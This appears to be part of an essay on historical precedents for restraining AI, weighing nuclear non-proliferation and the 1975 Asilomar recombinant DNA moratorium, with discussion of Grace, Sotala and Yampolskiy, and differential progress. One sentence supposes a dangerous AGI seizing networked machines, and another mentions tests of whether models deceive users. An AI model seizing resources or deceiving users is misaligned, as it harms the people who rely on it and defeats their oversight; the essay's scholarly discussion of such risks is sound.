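In March 1963, when four countries had tested a bomb, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 there were probably seven: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, India, which had tested a device in 1974, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has weapons. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet weapons on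 their territory to Russia.

Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline for judging arms control. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen if negotiations failed, so he had a reason to choose alarming numbers. Forecasters of the time also tended to count countries that could build a bomb, many of which turned out not to want one. The gap between the fifteen or twenty nuclear-armed countries he forecast and the actual seven overstates what arms control achieved.

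It is harder to say how much of the restraint came from the treaty. Sweden had a serious weapons programme in the 1950s and gave it up before the treaty came into force. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry first and joined the treaty afterwards. Taiwan joined early but kept working towards a bomb until 1988, when a senior scientist defected and the United States forced the government to stop. American pressure mattered most there, but the treaty had put inspectors in Taiwan and given the United States a promise to cite.

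Countries that do not want nuclear weapons are the most likely to promise never to build them, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that countries were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after ratifying. Their correction depends on estimating how much each country already wanted a bomb, which nobody can observe directly. The treaty probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, alongside American alliances, export controls and the cost of building a bomb.

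None of the writers in the table is known to have made this kind of assessment, though More needed it most because he claimed that the world had failed.

### Asilomar before 2015

The AI-risk writers paid much less attention to the biologists. Dyson was the only person in the table who had discussed the moratorium at any length before 2015, and he was writing about biotechnology and freedom of research. The AAAI panel took its setting and format from the 1975 conference but did not publish a study of it. Kurzweil wrote a few sentences about the Asilomar guidelines in Time in December 2014. He said they had worked very well for 39 years and offered them as a reason to think people could keep AI safe.

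Sotala and Yampolskiy's discussion of regulation and relinquishment covers review boards, treaties and even 15th-century China, but it does not mention Asilomar. They were summarising a literature of hundreds of works and would probably have included any substantial account of Asilomar and AI. A passing reference in one of the longer books would not weaken this inference much.

Early AI-risk writers' neglect of the Asilomar moratorium is strange, because it was the best-known case of scientists stopping their own work before anyone was harmed. One likely reason is that these writers were worried about an arms race between states, and nuclear weapons were the natural comparison. Asilomar was also awkward to use because both sides of the argument could cite it.

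### What Grace compared

Grace took six features to look for in the history of recombinant DNA from Berger's doubts about preparing for AI. If the biologists had succeeded despite those features, the features would be weaker reasons to give up on preparing for AI.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Grace's comparison with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is new | The organisms were new, but mutants and imported species had posed similar problems | AI is probably newer |
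| Few eminent scientists are worried | Many were, and three of the five organisers won Nobel Prizes | AI had less support from its own field |
| The prediction is complicated | Experts from several fields had to rely partly on intuition | Neither is clearly simpler |
| The response is useful only against this danger | Mostly true, except that laboratories became safer | Hard to compare |
| There is little feedback | Nobody can easily recall an escaped germ | Broadly similar |
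| People act at least 15 years ahead | She found no sign that they did | The clearest difference |

She asked separately whether the cause of the danger was new and whether the remedy was new. Nature produces many harmless organisms and very few deadly ones, but nobody could assume a laboratory would produce them in the same proportions. Even so, doctors would probably treat a new disease much as they treat old ones, with gloves, quarantine and hospital beds. People discussing AI, however, had to think about government by machines, for which nobody had a standard procedure.

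The biologists' reasoning was at least as speculative as later reasoning about AI risk. Allan Campbell, who would propose relaxing the NIH rules in 1981, considered what might happen if researchers gave the genes for fixing nitrogen to organisms that lacked them. He thought a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, but that a disturbance to the planet's chemical cycles would matter far more than a few thousand extra cancer deaths. Bernard Davis, by contrast, reasoned from natural selection that the new organisms would compete badly in the wild and posed no threat to the public.

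Grace used climate change to explain what she meant by feedback. People cannot practise preventing the collapse of an ocean current, but they can measure carbon dioxide every year and see whether they are reducing the cause. She found no equally good measure for recombinant DNA. AI researchers have since developed some partial substitutes, such as tests of whether a model will deceive its users, though nobody knows how closely these track the danger the early writers feared.

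Her evidence came from interviews with Berg, Baltimore and Church, from Krimsky's history of the controversy, and from documents and recollections of the period. She was open about how thin some of it was, and her notes, which quote the sources at length, take up more pages than her text. One obvious weakness of the interviews is that Berg and Baltimore were remembering events from forty years earlier, and both had helped to organise the conference they were judging. Krimsky is a useful check because he was much more critical. He agrees with the organisers on timing, since he complained that the participants had looked only at experiments they wanted to do themselves.

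Grace also considered whether quiet preparation years earlier had made the 1974 response possible, and found little sign that it had. But in 1970, Maxine Singer had invited Berg to dinner with her friend Leon Kass, a bioethicist. Kass followed up with written recommendations, including one to draw attention to ethical problems by writing to a journal. Three years later, Singer and Söll made their letter from the Gordon Conference public. Grace could not tell whether Kass's advice had influenced that decision.

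Grace's verdict on Asilomar was mixed. The biologists had faced a fairly new and complicated danger with little feedback, agreed on a response, and carried it out, which counts against the view that such efforts are bound to fail. But they had the support of leading scientists and were dealing with experiments already under way. Nobody there seems to have tried to act fifteen years ahead of a danger, so Grace could not tell from this case whether such early action can work, which was the question that mattered most for AI.

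The study is dated July 2015, after most of the pessimists had reached their conclusions. Yudkowsky had called Joy's remedies "unworkable" in a 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: Bill Joy again*, while agreeing that the threats were "more or less real". Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey had gone online the previous December. The pessimists may still have been right, since most of their arguments concerned the nature of AI, but they had not tested their conclusions against the one precedent in which researchers stopped work.

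### Who benefited from Asilomar

Historians and social scientists have argued about Asilomar for decades, mostly about who should decide. The organisers left out weapons and human genetic engineering, and they excluded most outsiders. Krimsky noticed that they also ignored what companies might do with the technology. According to Grace, the organisers edited their statement again after the participants voted for it, and some participants disliked the changes.

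*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) collects later versions of this criticism. Ben Hurlbut, a historian of science, thinks that the public should decide what technology is for, and that the Asilomar model gives this decision to people who may profit from it. Others object that in the usual account of Asilomar, the public's only role is to learn from scientists when to worry. On this view, the conference was a success mainly for biologists, who kept control of their research and avoided stricter laws.

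A meeting in 2000 for Asilomar's 25th anniversary reached a similar conclusion in milder terms. The participants, who included some of the original organisers along with philosophers, historians, lawyers and officials, agreed that scientists could no longer settle such questions among themselves. Views on biotechnology had become too polarised, many biologists had commercial interests, and the dispute over genetically modified food had shown that promising containment would not satisfy people with other objections.

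Berg defended the narrow agenda by arguing that it made agreement possible. He and Baltimore thought the method worked because the questions were scientific, and they did not expect it to work for stem cells, where people disagreed about morals. Berg also thought the journalists' presence had kept the scientists from looking like a secret committee.

The guidelines' record supports him up to a point. NIH began with strict rules, loosened them as evidence came in, and had revised them nearly thirty times by 2010. Congress would have struggled to change a statute that often. By the mid-1990s, most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special approval, and good high schools were teaching some of them. Berg and Church also credited the conference with making laboratories safer at a time when many newcomers had never learned to handle microbes.

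The Asilomar guidelines probably never faced a serious danger, so the absence of accidents is weak evidence that they worked. The narrow agenda had a drawback, since it left the Soviet weapons programme untouched. Baltimore told Grace that concern about engineered weapons had probably also drawn attention away from natural germs, which he still considered more promising as weapons.

The critics raise a problem that the early writers missed. The biologists who wrote the Asilomar rules wanted their research to continue, and the rules were partly a way to get back to it. That makes Asilomar a better precedent for making research safer than for stopping it. Blue and Hogan think the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 have the same fault and help the industry govern itself. They also point out that the biologists paused first and used the time to write rules, while the Future of Life Institute published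 its principles first and asked for a pause six years later.

### The survey's case for regulation

Sotala and Yampolskiy listed many obstacles to regulating AGI, including some that had little to do with inspectors or arms races. For example, companies with money at stake would lobby for or against the rules, which might then serve those companies' interests instead of everyone's. The two were still "generally supportive of regulation". They noted that many technologies had come under international regulation despite great difficulties, and they thought an AGI arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes. They named regulation among the most promising medium-term approaches, though they did not know what form would work best.

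Sotala and Yampolskiy gave no examples of these successes in that passage, although much of the argument depends on the claim. They examined relinquishment more critically. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer mainly concerned with genetic engineering, had suggested stopping AGI research too. He cited China's decision to give up ocean voyages in the 15th century, Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 17th, and Western decisions against the pesticide DDT, the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that China now has a navy, Japan fought in the Second World War, Americans grow modified crops, and DDT and CFCs had good substitutes.

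The reply about substitutes is strong, since nothing obvious could replace AGI. The other replies show only that relinquishment did not last forever. Historians dispute how far Japan gave up its guns, but if it did so for two centuries, a delay that long would satisfy nearly everyone who wants to delay AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy asked for an example of a general-purpose technology that people had given up "for good". They did not ask whether any regulated technology had been as general as AGI, a question that would have made their case for regulation look weaker too.

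James Hughes, a sociologist, also accepted regulation but rejected relinquishment. He thought biological weapons were a bad example for Joy to use, because no country had given up peaceful vaccine research and a ban on AGI could not draw an equally clear line. He expected outlawed technologies to move abroad, and preferred the kind of state agencies and international cooperation that had governed earlier technologies.

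### Working on safety instead

Many people who feared AGI worked on differential progress because they could start without anyone's permission, which made it what Yudkowsky called a local strategy. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of MIRI called their version "differential intellectual progress", which in AI means solving safety problems before other researchers work out how to build AGI. The work would still be useful if a treaty came later, since somebody would have to know what a safe system looked like. Pessimistic readings of nuclear history and Asilomar made this approach look like the only one left, which was convenient for MIRI because it already did this kind of research. But the choice did not depend on any particular reading of that history.

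One difficulty with the plan is knowing what to speed up. Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned that improving computer networks might give a dangerous AGI more machines to seize, or might make the networks harder to attack. Some people wanted to delay AGI until philosophers had worked out what goals to give it, while others wanted to build it soon, when hardware would still be slow enough to keep progress gradual.

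More broadly, Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* argues that society should become wiser before it becomes more powerful. Tomasik imagined people in the Middle Ages developing technology fast enough to reach the verge of AGI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved too, but they would have lacked the centuries of experience that people have since gained. He recognised that slowing down could backfire if only careful people did it. But he guessed that if the United States slowed and China did not, the harm would be small compared with the benefit of slower progress everywhere, partly because American research sets the pace for military technology in other countries. Few of the writers in the table would have agreed with him about the effect of a slowdown by the United States alone.

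### Two cases and the ones left out

Two cases cannot support a general rule about restraint. Suppose, generously, that recombinant DNA was a clear success, the bomb was a clear failure, and every attempt at restraint has the same unknown chance of succeeding. If every value of that chance is treated as equally likely at the start, then after one success and one failure there is a 90 per cent probability that it lies between about 14 and 86 per cent. Real attempts also differ from one another. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and these two cases cover at most two of them. Nobody can tell from them whether the biologists succeeded because their field was small, because the pause was short, or because the work mattered little to armies.

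Asilomar and nuclear arms control are not independent cases, since the biologists remembered Hiroshima and some were cautious partly because of it. Both cases are also famous for their drama, and a technology that people quietly dropped early may never get a history. Missing such cases makes restraint look rarer than it is. Yudkowsky worried about the neglect of failed campaigns, which makes restraint look easier than it is.

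Other cases were available, and the law professor Hank Greely listed several in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* in 2015. Scientists had almost universally rejected the cloning of human babies, some governments had banned it, and the few claims to have done it were unproven. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that might make viruses more dangerous. Nearly 200 experts met at Asilomar in 2010 to discuss deliberately cooling the climate, and recommended open research and public consent, apparently without calling for a moratorium. Greely thought that a couple of examples could not show whether the Asilomar process was effective.

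Later events added some evidence. In December 2017 the government lifted its funding pause on the virus experiments and replaced it with a review of each proposal. Gene editing is a closer test, because Berg and Baltimore helped to organise the 2015 call to hold off on heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since, which makes the norm fairly successful if the world can tolerate one violation.

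The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons might have helped answer Grace's question about early action. Governments agreed to prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before any army was known to have used them widely. They gave up little, because their armies could keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Prototypes already existed, so the case shows governments acting before a disaster, but by a few years rather than fifteen.

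Grace later considered a wider range of cases. Her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" lists technologies that people held back even though somebody stood to gain from them, such as nuclear power, gene drives, human cloning and many kinds of medical research. The list is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but it answers Shulman and Armstrong less well, because few of these cases involved a government that feared a rival would gain a decisive military advantage by going ahead.
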